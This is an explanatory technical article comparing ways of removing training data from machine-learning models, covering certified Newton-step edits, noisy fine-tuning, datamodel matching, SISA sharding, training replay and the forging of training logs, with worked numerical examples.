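# Editing a trained model versus retraining it to remove data: how close the edited model comes

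## What it means to remove data from a trained model

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen training records, and of whatever a model learned from them, after the model has been trained. Developers need it when some of the data turn out to be private, poisoned, mislabelled or dangerous. The sure method is to train a new model on the remaining data. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) puts the time and cost of doing so at several weeks and millions of dollars for some models, and models have grown since. The alternative is to edit the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on those records. Cleaning both the training set and the models built from it is called data sanitation. How close an edited model comes to the one that retraining would have produced is still an open question.

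The idea and its name go back to 2015, when Cao and Yang argued in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* that people need systems to forget for reasons of privacy, security and usability. In one of their examples, a colleague in their lab lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the television show "Jeopardy!", and news about the show kept arriving on the colleague's phone even after he deleted the search.

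Demand for data removal grew as privacy law and trained models developed. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people withdraw consent to the use of their data in certain circumstances. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) open *Making AI Forget You* with an email that one of them had received from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn, and researchers could no longer use their data, but researchers had already trained thousands of classifiers on the collection. Language models have since led to copyright and licensing disputes, which Yoon, Jun and No (2026) list in *Position* among the current sources of deletion requests.

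### What stays behind when a record goes

A naive Bayes classifier, the simplest kind of spam filter, works from counts. Suppose its training set holds 100 emails labelled as spam, and 20 of them contain the word "invoice". The filter stores the ratio, 0.20, as the chance that a spam email contains that word. Someone then discovers that 10 of the 20 were real invoices that an annotator had marked as spam by mistake. Deleting those emails from the dataset doesn't change the filter, because it uses the stored ratio and not the dataset, so real invoices keep landing in the spam folder.

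This filter is easy to repair. Subtracting 10 from both counts changes the ratio to 10/90, or about 0.11, exactly what recounting the cleaned dataset would give. Cao and Yang built their method on this kind of arithmetic. They rewrote learning algorithms to make the model depend only on a few stored sums, then removed a record by subtracting its contribution from each sum. On a rebuilt version of Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, retraining took 26 hours and the subtraction took just under a second. The retrained and edited detectors gave the same prediction on every test sample.

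A neural network does not store a separate record of what each training example contributed. Training adjusts the network's numbers, called weights, through a long series of small corrections, and each correction depends on where the earlier ones left the weights. Removing one record near the start may therefore change every later step. *Machine Unlearning* (Cosentino, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) describes the influence of a single example in the trained network as entangled with that of many others and spread through several layers, so there is no separate contribution to subtract.

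Data whose influence remains in a model can do harm. Cao and Yang cite an attack on spam detection in which mislabelling 3% of the training data was enough to damage the detector significantly. In *Descent-to-Delete*, Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) point out that outsiders can extract information about particular training records from models trained in the standard ways, which is a danger when those records are private.

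### Two spreads of models

The training set D consists of the forget set F, the records whose effect must be removed, and the retain set R, all the other records. Training on all of D with procedure A gives the original model, A(D). Training from scratch on R alone with the same procedure gives the retrained model, A(R), which papers often call the oracle or the gold standard. Changing the original model with a shorter editing procedure U gives the edited model, U(A(D), D, F).

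Training usually starts from random weights and takes the records in random order. Two runs on the same retain set end at different weights and may disagree on some inputs, so retraining yields a distribution of possible models, some likelier than others. Editing also yields a distribution, because the original model came from a random run and the edit may add more randomness. How close an edit comes to retraining therefore depends on how well the two distributions match. This randomness also complicates experiments. When Cosma and Finke (2026) compared the internal representations of edited and retrained networks in *RULER*, they started the original and retrained models from the same random seed so that differences between seeds would not mix with the differences they were looking for.

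Cao and Yang knew that retraining is random, so they counted removal as complete if the edited system agreed with one of the systems that retraining could have produced. This rule is too lenient for privacy, because an edit might always produce a model that retraining yields once in a million runs. That model would pass, but anyone who saw it would have good reason to suspect an edit. Ginart and colleagues instead required the edited and retrained models to have the same distribution, which is what exact removal now means.

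Edited weights can lie very near the retrained ones and still reveal that a record was in the training set. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a linear model in which every record has an input feature to itself, so that a weight stays at zero unless its record was in the training set. If an edit shrinks one of these weights from 3 to 0.001, the model is very near the retrained one, but the weight still reveals the record's presence because retraining would have left it at exactly zero.

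### The (ε, δ) definition

The usual definition of approximate removal avoids both problems by working with probabilities. It comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a published result can reveal about any one person's data. Ginart and colleagues proposed the adaptation, and Neel and colleagues extended it to long sequences of additions and deletions. An editing procedure achieves (ε, δ)-removal if, for every set S of possible models,

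Pr[edited model ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model ∈ S] + δ, and

Pr[retrained model ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[edited model ∈ S] + δ.

This condition means that, for any property a model might have, editing produces models with that property about as often as retraining does. The number ε sets the factor by which the two frequencies may differ, and δ is a small extra allowance added to that. The condition applies in both directions so that editing can neither overproduce some kind of model nor avoid a kind that retraining regularly produces.

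Suppose δ is zero, S is the set of models that classify a certain email as spam, and 10% of retrained models are in S. If ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so between about 9% and 11% of edited models must also be in S. If ε = 2, the factor is about 7.39, so the share of edited models in S can be anywhere from about 1.4% to 74%.

Suppose an auditor uses a test to tell whether a model has been edited, and the test wrongly flags 5% of retrained models. At ε = 0.1, no such test can flag more than 5.5% of edited models, which is hardly better than flagging models at random. At ε = 2, a test might flag 37%. A guarantee with ε = 2 therefore does limit what the auditor can detect, but only loosely, and saying that an edit "satisfies (ε, δ)-removal" means little without the values of ε and δ.

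The allowance δ covers rare failures. With δ = 0.001, up to one edited model in a thousand may be of a kind that retraining would never produce. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the removal is exact. Removal is certified when someone has proved a bound on ε and δ. For most edits of deep networks, nobody has such a proof, as Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, so researchers have to estimate ε from experiments.

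Similar definitions of data removal can provide different guarantees. Some compare the edited model with one retrained without the forget set. Others, as *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) sets out, compare it with a model that was trained without the forget set and then put through the editing procedure with nothing to delete. If the procedure adds noise to the weights, both models in this second comparison have noise, so the edited model can meet the definition even when both are worse than a plainly retrained one. Neel and colleagues also distinguish a guarantee about the published model from a stricter one that includes the internal copy a company keeps and will edit again.

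Closeness can be measured in ways other than (ε, δ). Yoon and colleagues allow any sensible distance between the distributions, whether of weights or of behaviour, with a stated tolerance, as long as retraining without the forget set remains the baseline.

### Why failure on the forget set is the wrong test

A model retrained without the forget set may well still classify some of those records correctly, because it has learned from similar records that stayed in the training data. Checking whether an edited model gets the forget set wrong is therefore not a reliable test of the edit. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a dataset of shapes in which the forget set holds two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three shapes still classifies the two circles correctly, because many other circles remain,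 but it gets the star wrong, because few other stars do.

The same happens with real data. Cosentino and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort 108,000 news items into four topics, and then retrained it without 30,000 of them. On the deleted items, the original model scored 0.95 and the retrained model 0.93. The retrained model also scored 0.93 on test items that neither model had trained on, so it did as well on the deleted items as on other unseen news. An edit that cut accuracy on the deleted items to 0.25, the level of random guessing among four topics, would have taken the model far from the retrained one.

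Mislabelled records are where a large change is to be expected. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a cat with the label "chair". A model can fit that label if the photograph is in its training set, but no model would arrive at "chair" without it. A standard score for this, due to the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, is a simple subtraction:

memorisation = Pr[model trained with the record gives its label] − Pr[model trained without the record gives its label].

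The score is near 1 for the cat and near 0 for one circle among many. The edit should remove the difference that training on the record made and keep whatever the model would have learned without it. Triantafillou and colleagues conclude that if the forget set contains only records with very low scores, the model needs no editing.

### What an edit has to achieve, and the main ways to try

An edited model must be close to the retrained model, stay useful on everything other than the removed data, and take less compute to produce than retraining. The problem is hard because an edit must meet all three requirements at once. Retraining meets the first two but saves no compute. Leaving the original model unchanged keeps it useful and takes no compute, but doesn't remove the data.

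Triantafillou and colleagues (2024) report on a competition that combined the three demands into one score. At NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2023, nearly 1,200 teams tried to remove some users' photographs from a model that guesses a person's age from a face. The organisers cut off any edit that took more than about a fifth of the time of retraining. They then multiplied a closeness score by two ratios of the edited model's accuracy to the retrained model's, one measured on the retain set and the other on test data.

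The organisers measured closeness only through the models' outputs on forget-set photographs, so they needed the accuracy terms to check for damage elsewhere. These terms would be redundant if closeness were measured fully, since a model indistinguishable from a retrained one would be just as accurate.

Most edits belong to one of four families, though methods often mix them.

- Further training on the retain set, or fine-tuning, continues ordinary training without the forget set and relies on the tendency of neural networks to lose what new training does not reinforce.
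- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set, adjusting the weights so as to raise the model's error on those records; a common variant, NegGrad+, adds ordinary training on the retain set to protect the rest.
- Distillation trains a copy of the model to match a "teacher" model's outputs; in the method SCRUB the teacher is the original model, and the copy learns to agree with it on the retain set and to disagree on the forget set.
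- Second-order updates use the slope and the curvature of the training loss to estimate where the weights would have settled without the forget set, and move them there in a single step.

A developer can also retrain only the part of a model that saw the forget set, which takes less computation than full retraining but is not an edit. The editing procedures are short. In Cosma and Finke's main experiments, the original training took 50 passes over the data. Gradient ascent took 5 passes over the forget set, and fine-tuning, NegGrad+ and SCRUB ran for 10 passes each.

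Second-order updates deserve a closer look, because they are the family in which a proof is sometimes possible. Guo and colleagues write the step as

new weights = old weights + H⁻¹Δ,

where Δ is the removed record's share of the loss gradient (the slope) and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining records (the curvature). For least-squares regression the loss is exactly quadratic, so the step lands precisely on the retrained weights. For logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no classification, it lands slightly off, and the small error that remains could still give the record away, like the 0.001 in the linear model above. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random term to the loss during the original training, large enough to drown the error, and from the size of the error and the amount of noise they prove values for ε and δ. The proof needs a convex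 loss, one with no false valleys for training to settle in. Deep networks do not have one.

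## The case for editing

A model retrained without a few of its million training records would learn mostly the same things as the original, because most of what it learns comes from patterns that many records share. Retraining therefore uses most of its computation to relearn what the original model already learned. Editing could avoid this by making only the small change the deletion requires. For convex models, researchers can prove that a short calculation makes this change almost perfectly. The proofs are weaker for deep networks, but some edits have come close to matching retraining in experiments.

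### One step to the retrained weights

When training on a convex loss ends, the slopes of the individual records' losses add up to zero. Deleting a record upsets this balance. If that record's loss has slope Δ at the old weights w*, the total loss on the remaining records has slope −Δ there.

Retraining would move to the weights where the slope on the remaining records is zero again. The curvature matrix H describes how quickly that slope changes as the weights move, so at weights w near w* the slope is about

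−Δ + H(w − w*).

Setting this to zero and solving for w gives w = w* + H⁻¹Δ, the second-order update of Guo and colleagues, known as a Newton step.

A model with a single weight, which it uses as its guess for every record, has the smallest squared error when that weight is the average of the records. If ten records average 5 and someone deletes a record with the value 14, then Δ, the gradient of the deleted record's error, is 2 × (5 − 14) = −18, and H, the second derivative of the total error on the other nine, is 2 × 9 = 18. The edit therefore changes the weight by −18/18 = −1, from 5 to 4. Retraining also gives 4, because the remaining nine records add up to 36.

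With losses other than squared error, the curvature changes between the old weights and the new ones, so a step based on the curvature at the old weights misses the new optimum slightly. The error is roughly the distance between the two sets of weights times the change in curvature along the way. That change is proportional to the distance, so the error shrinks with the distance squared, and the distance is short. Neel and colleagues prove that deleting one of n records moves the optimum by at most 2L/(λn), where L is the steepest slope that any record's loss can have and λ is the smallest curvature.

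Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, turned this reasoning into a bound. If k records go at once, the step lands within

2ML²k² / (λ³n²)

of the retrained weights, where M limits how fast the curvature can change. With 100,000 records and L, λ and M all equal to 1, deleting one record moves the optimum by at most 0.00002, and the Newton step ends within 0.0000000002 of it. Deleting 100 records at once makes the bound 10,000 times larger, but that is still only 0.000002.

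### Turning the distance into a certificate

To hide the small remaining error, Sekhari and colleagues add a random number from a bell curve to every weight of the edited model. They compare the result with a retrained model that has received the same kind of noise. Each procedure produces a cloud of possible models, and the centres of the two clouds are at most r apart, where r is the bound above. If the clouds are much wider than r, they overlap almost completely, and someone who sees one model can hardly tell which procedure produced it.

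The (ε, δ) condition holds if the noise has standard deviation

σ = (r/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the square root is about 4.8, so the noise must be roughly five times as wide as the distance it hides. In the example with one deleted record, the noise comes to about 0.000000001 per weight, which would hardly affect the predictions. The model used for comparison has noise too, but so little that it is practically the same as a model retrained without noise.

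Guo and colleagues need a different proof because their noise is the random term b·w in the training loss. The Newton step leaves a small slope u in the loss on the remaining records, so the edited weights don't quite minimize that loss, but they exactly minimize the same loss with b − u in place of b. If u is small compared with the spread of b, then b and b − u are almost equally likely to be drawn, so retraining produces the edited weights almost as often as editing does.

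Neel and colleagues avoid computing H, which takes a lot of computation for a model with many weights. They run ordinary gradient descent on the remaining data, starting from the old weights, and add noise at the end. If the largest curvature is three times the smallest, each step halves the distance to the new optimum, and ten steps reduce it by a factor of about 1,000. Retraining takes the same kind of steps but starts much further from the optimum.

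A developer could instead train with differential privacy from the start, so that no record leaves much of a trace. This takes more noise, because the noise has to hide each record's whole influence, not just the error left after an edit. Sekhari and colleagues compared how many records each approach can delete before performance on new data drops. Leaving out constants, the limit is n/√d for differential privacy and n/d^(1/4) for their edit, where n is the number of training records and d is the number of weights. For a model with 10,000 weights, those limits are a hundredth and a tenth of the records. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) later removed the dependence on d for forget sets that resemble the rest of the data.

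The method also works in practice. Guo and colleagues tested it on a million photographs from LSUN, a collection of scenes. A network trained on public images turned each photograph into a list of features, and linear classifiers learned to recognise scenes from those features. Removing data took 0.48 seconds, while retraining the classifiers took 124 seconds. Preparing the model for more than 10,000 removals lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. On handwritten digits, the true leftover slope was far smaller than the bound they could compute, so the edited models were closer to retrained ones than the certificate guaranteed.

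One Newton step is enough to delete a record when records far outnumber weights. When the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of records, *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that deleting even one record takes at least two steps if the model is to stay accurate. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) gives a Newton-type method that converges quickly even if the new optimum is far from the old one. The method also fits the noise to the curvature, whereas earlier methods added the same amount in every direction.

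### Certificates for neural networks

The LSUN experiment covers a common case, in which the deep part of a model learned only from public data. A developer can then leave that part unchanged and edit the convex layer on top. Most of the proofs fail if the deep part also learned from the private data.

Editing methods that use a Newton step need the loss to have a single minimum. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) explains that researchers assume convexity, together with a strongly convex penalty on the weights, to guarantee one. The loss of a deep network has many minima, so retraining may end far from the original weights even after a small deletion. The loss may also be flat or curve downwards in some directions, in which case the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ may not exist or the Newton step may lead to a point that is not a minimum. The formulas also contain constants such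 as L and M, which are impractical to determine for most modern networks.

*A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a partial repair that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024. They add a positive constant to the diagonal of H, large enough to make every direction curve upwards, so the step always exists. However, *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* points out that Zhang and colleagues' certificate still requires a smooth loss and knowledge of the smallest curvature at the best weights.

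*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) introduced a noisy fine-tuning method that assumes nothing about the loss. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, describes noisy fine-tuning as the typical approach for non-convex models.

1. Shrink the original weights, if necessary, until their overall length is at most C₀.
2. Compute the slope of the loss on a batch of retained records, and shrink it to length C₁ if it is longer.
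3. Move the weights a little way downhill and add random noise to all of them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the certificate holds, then continue ordinary training on the retain set without noise.

This works because of how the edited model compares with a retrained model put through the same procedure. After the shrinking, the two models are at most 2C₀ apart. Every slope has a limited length, so the two runs can separate only slowly, while each round of noise hides some of the distance between them. After enough rounds, the noise hides all of it, up to the chosen ε and δ. The ordinary training at the end never uses the forget set, so it cannot weaken the certificate.

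The experiments used small networks and deleted a random tenth of the data, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, editing a network with 20,000 weights took 10 passes over the data to reach 40% accuracy, while retraining took 18. Reaching 50% took 23 passes with editing and 30 with retraining. In a harder test on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the edit changed only the last layers of a network pretrained on public images. Editing took 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy, and retraining took 34. These savings are modest, and 50% on CIFAR-10 is far below what a good network achieves.

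The noise cut accuracy almost to zero before ordinary training restored it, but larger networks may not recover. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) ran noisy fine-tuning on ViT-Tiny, a small image-recognition network. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further training steps did not bring it back. This happens because the total noise grows with the number of weights. Noise of size σ on each of d weights moves the network by about σ√d, which is a thousand times σ for a million weights, while the useful part of each step has a fixed maximum length.

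Dolgova and Stich therefore split the weight space into blocks and add noise to one block at a time, keeping the others fixed. The noise within a block is as strong as before and the certificate has the same ε and δ, but each step disturbs the network less. This prevented much of the collapse on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

They also describe a more basic obstacle. The standard certificate for noisy fine-tuning holds for any two starting points, including a network with random weights. Suppose that 1,000 steps of editing, starting from the trained network, end in poor accuracy only 5% of the time. At ε = 1, the same steps starting from random weights can then do so no more than about 14% of the time. Running those steps from random weights is retraining on the retain set, so an edit with this kind of certificate cannot be both accurate and much faster than retraining.

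One approach replaces the worst-case distance between starting points with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. A smaller distance requires less noise, but the certificate then holds only if the estimate is right, and checking it directly requires retraining.

### Why deep networks are hard to edit

Developers usually edit large networks without a certificate, by fine-tuning on the retain set or by gradient ascent on the forget set. Fine-tuning works by correcting errors, and a large network may already fit its training data so well that few remain.

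*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) analyzes edits that move the weights by some combination of the slope of the loss on the retain set, its slope on the forget set and random noise. The Newton step is one such edit. The paper proves that in the extreme case, where the original model fits every training record exactly, both slopes are zero and the edit only adds noise. Real networks seldom fit their data exactly, so some slope remains, but it may be a poor guide to the weights that retraining would have produced.

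In *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) trained a linear model with 400 weights on 100 records, then retrained it without five of them. Less than 0.01% of the difference between the original and retrained weights lay in directions that affect predictions on the retained records. An edit could make almost the entire change without altering any of those predictions, so errors on the retained records gave almost no guidance on how to reach the retrained weights.

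Gradient ascent does use the forget set, but the developer can't tell when to stop. The loss on each deleted record should rise to what it would be in a retrained model, which nobody knows without retraining. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing-targets problem and credit Hayes and colleagues with identifying it. In the earlier example of two circles and a star, the loss on the circles should barely change, while the loss on the star should rise a lot. Stopping early leaves the model partly remembering the star, but continuing until the star is gone may make the model worse at those circles than any retrained model would be.

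Georgiev and colleagues followed individual CIFAR-10 pictures through SCRUB, a distillation method. Different pictures came closest to their retrained values at different times, and many then moved away again, so no stopping time suited them all. Keeping the loss low on the retain set can also move the edited model away from the retrained one, because a retrained model would do worse on retained pictures that closely resemble the deleted ones.

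### Predicting the retrained model's outputs

Georgiev and colleagues began by imagining that a developer already had the retrained model's outputs, though not its weights, for the forget set and a sample of the retain set. The developer could then fine-tune the original model to reproduce those outputs by minimising the squared difference between the two models' scores for each class. The researchers call this oracle matching. Each record now has its own target, and once its scores match that target, the gradient of its loss is zero, so it stops pushing the scores further.

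To test the idea, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on Living-17, a subset of the ImageNet photograph collection. Some forget sets were random, and others were groups of similar pictures, such as dogs facing the same way. For each method they made 100 edited models and compared their outputs, picture by picture, with those of 100 retrained models. Their measure, KLoM, is zero when the two sets of outputs have the same distribution.

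Oracle matching came close to the retrained models using less than 5% of the computation of full retraining. Partly training a new model took more than 60% of that computation to get equally close on the forget set. Fine-tuning on a sample of about 4% of the training data was enough for the edited models to also match the retrained ones on pictures not used in the fine-tuning. These results are probably the best evidence that deep networks can be edited well. At least for these networks and forget sets, a little fine-tuning can turn the original model into one that behaves much like a retrained one. The difficulty is doing this without the retrained model's outputs, which oracle matching uses.

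For that, Georgiev and colleagues turned to data attribution, which estimates how much each training record contributes to a model's output on a particular input. They trained thousands of models on random halves of the training set and recorded every model's output for a given picture. A linear regression then assigned each training record i a number βᵢ, the amount by which the output tends to rise when that record is in the training set. Subtracting the contributions of the forget set gives the prediction:

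predicted retrained output = original output − sum of βᵢ over the forget set.

Suppose the original network gives a photograph a score of 4.0 for "dog", and three deleted photographs contributed 1.5, 0.3 and −0.1 to that score. The predicted score after retraining is 4.0 − 1.7 = 2.3. Simple addition works surprisingly well for a deep network. On the CIFAR-10 pictures tested, the predicted outputs closely followed those of models that had been retrained. Predictions that included only each record's effect on its own output, and ignored its effect on other records, were worse for groups of similar pictures but not for random forget sets.

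Correcting only the outputs would leave the deleted data in the weights and require a separate set of contributions for each new input. The last stage therefore fine-tunes the original model towards the predicted outputs, as in oracle matching. The full method, datamodel matching, did nearly as well as oracle matching with the true outputs. It beat all the earlier gradient-based edits in the comparison, which often left the model further from the retrained model than it was before editing.

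The edited models still differed from the retrained ones on the worst-matched pictures in the retain set and the held-out data, most of all on the retain set. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning undoes some of the original model's overfitting to the retain-set pictures. A retrained model would also overfit to them, so the edit would be removing overfitting that it should leave in place.

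The 5% figure also excludes the compute needed to produce the attributions. The main results relied on 20,000 models, each trained on half the data. Georgiev and colleagues tried between 1,000 and 40,000 models and found that 1,000 were enough for an effective edit, and that the benefit of adding more levelled off. Training even 1,000 such models takes far more compute than retraining once, so the method can save compute only if the same attributions serve many deletion requests.

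The attributions can also be estimated with TRAK, which approximates the same H⁻¹Δ calculation as the Newton step. In tests, TRAK used about a thousandth of the computation needed for the full attributions, and the resulting edits were worse but still better than those from earlier methods. So far the evidence comes from image classifiers with few classes. A language model chooses among many thousands of words, and estimating contributions to the score of every word would take a great deal of computation.

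### What a developer has to keep

Later work has looked for edits that don't need attribution. Block and colleagues aim for the simplest model that fits the retain set, for example the one with the smallest weights. Among the changes that leave the outputs on retained records the same, to a first approximation, their method chooses the one that makes the weights smallest. It alternates this step with ordinary training on the retain set. This lets it move the weights in directions that fine-tuning misses. They prove that the method reaches the target exactly for linear models, and it outperformed existing methods in their experiments on neural networks. However, the simplest model that fits the data is not necessarily the one that a developer's usual training would produce, so a network could come close to this target and still differ from a retrained one.

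All these methods need more than the original model and the forget set. The Newton step uses the curvature of the loss on the remaining records, noisy fine-tuning uses the records themselves, and datamodel matching uses attributions and a sample of the records. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that an edit cannot in general work without such information, because different training sets can produce the same model but require different models after the same deletion.

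A model that stores only the largest number in its training set will store 9 for both {3, 9} and {7, 9}. If someone deletes the 9, retraining gives 3 in the first case and 7 in the second, but the stored 9 alone is not enough to determine which result an edit should produce. Radić and colleagues also derive lower bounds on how much a model must memorise about its training data to handle any deletion request without further help.

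A developer who wants to edit a model later has to plan for it during training. With Sekhari and colleagues' method, the developer can discard the training records afterwards but must keep the whole curvature matrix, which has d² entries for a model with d weights. That is 100 million numbers for a model with 10,000 weights and a billion billion for one with a billion weights, so in practice the developer of a large network has to keep the retain set or find a smaller summary of it.

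## The case for retraining

Most editing methods need the retain set, and a developer who has kept it could retrain on it instead. An edited model once held whatever it learned from the deleted records, so someone has to show how much of that is left. The main argument for retraining is that it makes this measurement unnecessary, because the new model is never trained on those records. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in an earlier paper also titled *Machine Unlearning*, call this a certificate for the person who asked for the deletion. Filtering a language model's data before pretraining relies on the same reasoning.

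Bourtoule and colleagues reject certified edits because they want a deleted record to have no influence on the model, while an (ε, δ) guarantee allows a little. They also want a guarantee that people without technical training can understand, such as a promise to retrain the model without their data. For poisoned data, they require only that the model recover its lost accuracy, so their argument for retraining is strongest for personal data.

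### Retraining one part of the model

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) to avoid full retraining for every deletion request. It retrains only the part of the model that the deleted record could have influenced.

1. Split the training set at random into shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, and pass nothing between the models.
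3. Feed each model its shard in slices. Train on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, saving a copy of the weights (a checkpoint) before each new slice.
4. To make a prediction, run all the models and take a majority vote, or average the probabilities they give to each class.
5. To delete a record, find its shard and slice, load the checkpoint from before that slice, and train onwards without the record.

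The removal is exact because the checkpoint was saved before the model first trained on the record, and the other models never trained on it.

Suppose a developer splits 100,000 records into 20 shards of 5,000. Deleting one record means retraining one model on 4,999 records, about a twentieth of the work of retraining all 20. Slices reduce this further. With R slices, the average share of a shard's training that the developer has to repeat is

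2/3 + 1/(3R),

which is about 67% for 50 slices. More slices hardly help, because the last stages of training use nearly the whole shard and almost every deletion means repeating them. Shards and slices together bring the cost of one deletion down to about 3.4% of full retraining.

Now suppose that 20 people ask for deletion and each has a record in a different shard. All 20 models need retraining, so the shards save nothing. If K deletions fall at random among S shards and the developer handles them together, the expected share of the data to retrain on is about

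1 − (1 − 1/S)^K.

With 20 shards, 10 deletions require retraining 40% of the shards on average, 20 deletions require 64%, and 60 require 95%, even though 60 records are only 0.06% of the training set. Consistent with this, Bourtoule and colleagues find that sharding stops saving computation once there are more than about three requests per shard. Handling the 60 requests one at a time would take a twentieth of a full retraining's computation for each, or as much as three full retrainings in total, while a single full retraining could handle them all.

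SISA is therefore useful when requests are rare or urgent. Bourtoule and colleagues cite Google figures that suggest about one request per million records. In their tests with 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 deletions from a set of shopping records, but only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions from ImageNet. If developers can predict which people are likely to request deletion, they can group those people's records in a few shards so that fewer models need retraining.

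### What small shards cost

Each model in a SISA system learns from a small part of the data. ImageNet has about 1,280 photographs per class, so with 20 shards each model learns a class from about 64. SISA lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on the shopping records and on photographs of house numbers. On ImageNet it lost 19 points, even though an answer counted as correct if the right class was among the five best guesses. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting votes recovered about four points on average.

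Pretraining on public data helps more. Bourtoule and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and adapted it to CIFAR-100 using ten shards. Top-1 accuracy fell by about four points and top-5 accuracy by less than one. Like Guo and colleagues' scene classifiers, this approach depends on nobody asking to delete any of the pretraining data.

SISA is "exact" in the sense that it gives the same distribution of models as retraining all 20 small models. That distribution may be quite different from the one that retraining one large model would give. A developer who would otherwise have trained one large model accepts lower accuracy from the start, even if no deletion request ever arrives.

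The guarantee can also fail if people choose their deletion requests after seeing what the system does. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) demonstrates this even when outsiders see only the combined predictions. SISA keeps its original random split, and, as *Forget Unlearning* (2022) explains, a well-chosen series of requests can leave the remaining records in a pattern that a fresh split would be unlikely to produce. For example, one shard might be nearly empty while the others stay full. In the experiments in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, training with differential privacy reduced the problem and lowered accuracy only a little further.

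### Exact removal for language models

SISA would require a developer to train a whole language model on each shard. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) considers even partial retraining too expensive for models with billions of parameters, and points out that sharding can't help a model already trained without it. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) adds that exact methods often have to store many models.

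Some recent designs keep the data that people may want to delete in small, separate parts. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes three. S3T divides the data among small trainable components that it adds in sequence. LMEraser divides private data among separate prompts, which the developer can retune individually. A third method puts examples in the model's context instead of fine-tuning on them, so deleting data doesn't require changing the weights. With all three, removing data used to adapt a model takes little compute, but none of them removes data from the model's original pretraining.

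Abdullah X tested another approach, which replays the training run. During the original run, the developer logs the order of the records, the random seeds and the learning rates, and saves checkpoints. After a deletion request, the developer restarts training from the last checkpoint before the first deleted record, using the same order, seeds and learning rates but replacing each deleted record with a blank that has no effect on the loss.

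The experiments continued the training of existing models on small datasets. For Pythia 2.8B, a language model, the replay removed a random 5% of the new records and exactly matched all 2,775,208,960 parameters of a separate reference run. However, it took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original run's 3,183. If m deleted records are scattered at random through one pass over the data, the expected share of training to repeat is about m/(m + 1), which is half for one record and 95% for 20. The replay saves more time when all the deleted records came late in training. In one such test on a smaller model, it repeated only 41% of the steps.

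The edited model also matches one particular version of retraining. When Abdullah X dropped the deleted records and packed the rest into new batches, retraining produced different weights, although the training data were the same. Retraining from a fixed starting point on a fixed retain set may therefore not define a single model to match.

### The same weights from different data

A second argument against editing is that nobody can prove from a model's final weights that a record no longer influences it. Networks usually train on small batches of records, and each step changes the weights according to the average gradient of the loss over the batch. Different batches can have the same average gradient, so nobody can tell from a step which records produced it.

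Suppose the earlier model with a single weight is trained on 2, 14, 7 and 9, alternating between the batches {2, 14} and {7, 9}. Both batches average 8, so every step moves the weight towards 8, and training ends there. Someone then asks the developer to delete the 14. The developer could write a new training log that replaces every {2, 14} with {7, 9}. Each step in the new log still leads to the next saved weight, and the 14 no longer appears, but the model hasn't changed.

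Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, call this forging. The log they have in mind lists the weights at each step and the batch that came next. A checker repeats every step and accepts it if the result is close enough to the saved weights, because rounding differs between machines. If g(w, B) stands for the result of one training step from weights w on batch B, the forger needs a batch B′ without the deleted record such that

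distance between g(wₜ, B′) and wₜ₊₁ ≤ τ,

where wₜ and wₜ₊₁ are the saved weights before and after the step and τ is the checker's tolerance.

Large batches make forging easier. If the slopes of single records have variance σ², the average over a batch of b records has variance σ²/b, so any two large random batches have nearly the same average. Thudi and colleagues use this to prove that forging is possible for any tolerance above zero if the developer can choose the batch size and draw unlimited new data. Such a developer can add records to almost any dataset, then forge the enlarged dataset's logs from a second dataset that shares no records with it.

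Thudi and colleagues also tried forging on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They drew random batches that left out the deleted digit and kept the batch whose step came closest to the saved weights. With 1,000 digits per batch, the forged steps differed from the saved weights by only about 0.000001. They conclude that no one can prove a record was never used from the final weights or the series of weights leading to them, so a developer can only offer evidence about the procedure.

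### What follows from forging

Forging defeats any definition of removal, including Cao and Yang's, that accepts a model because some training run on the retain set could have produced it. The original model may already meet such a definition, in which case doing nothing would count as a successful edit.

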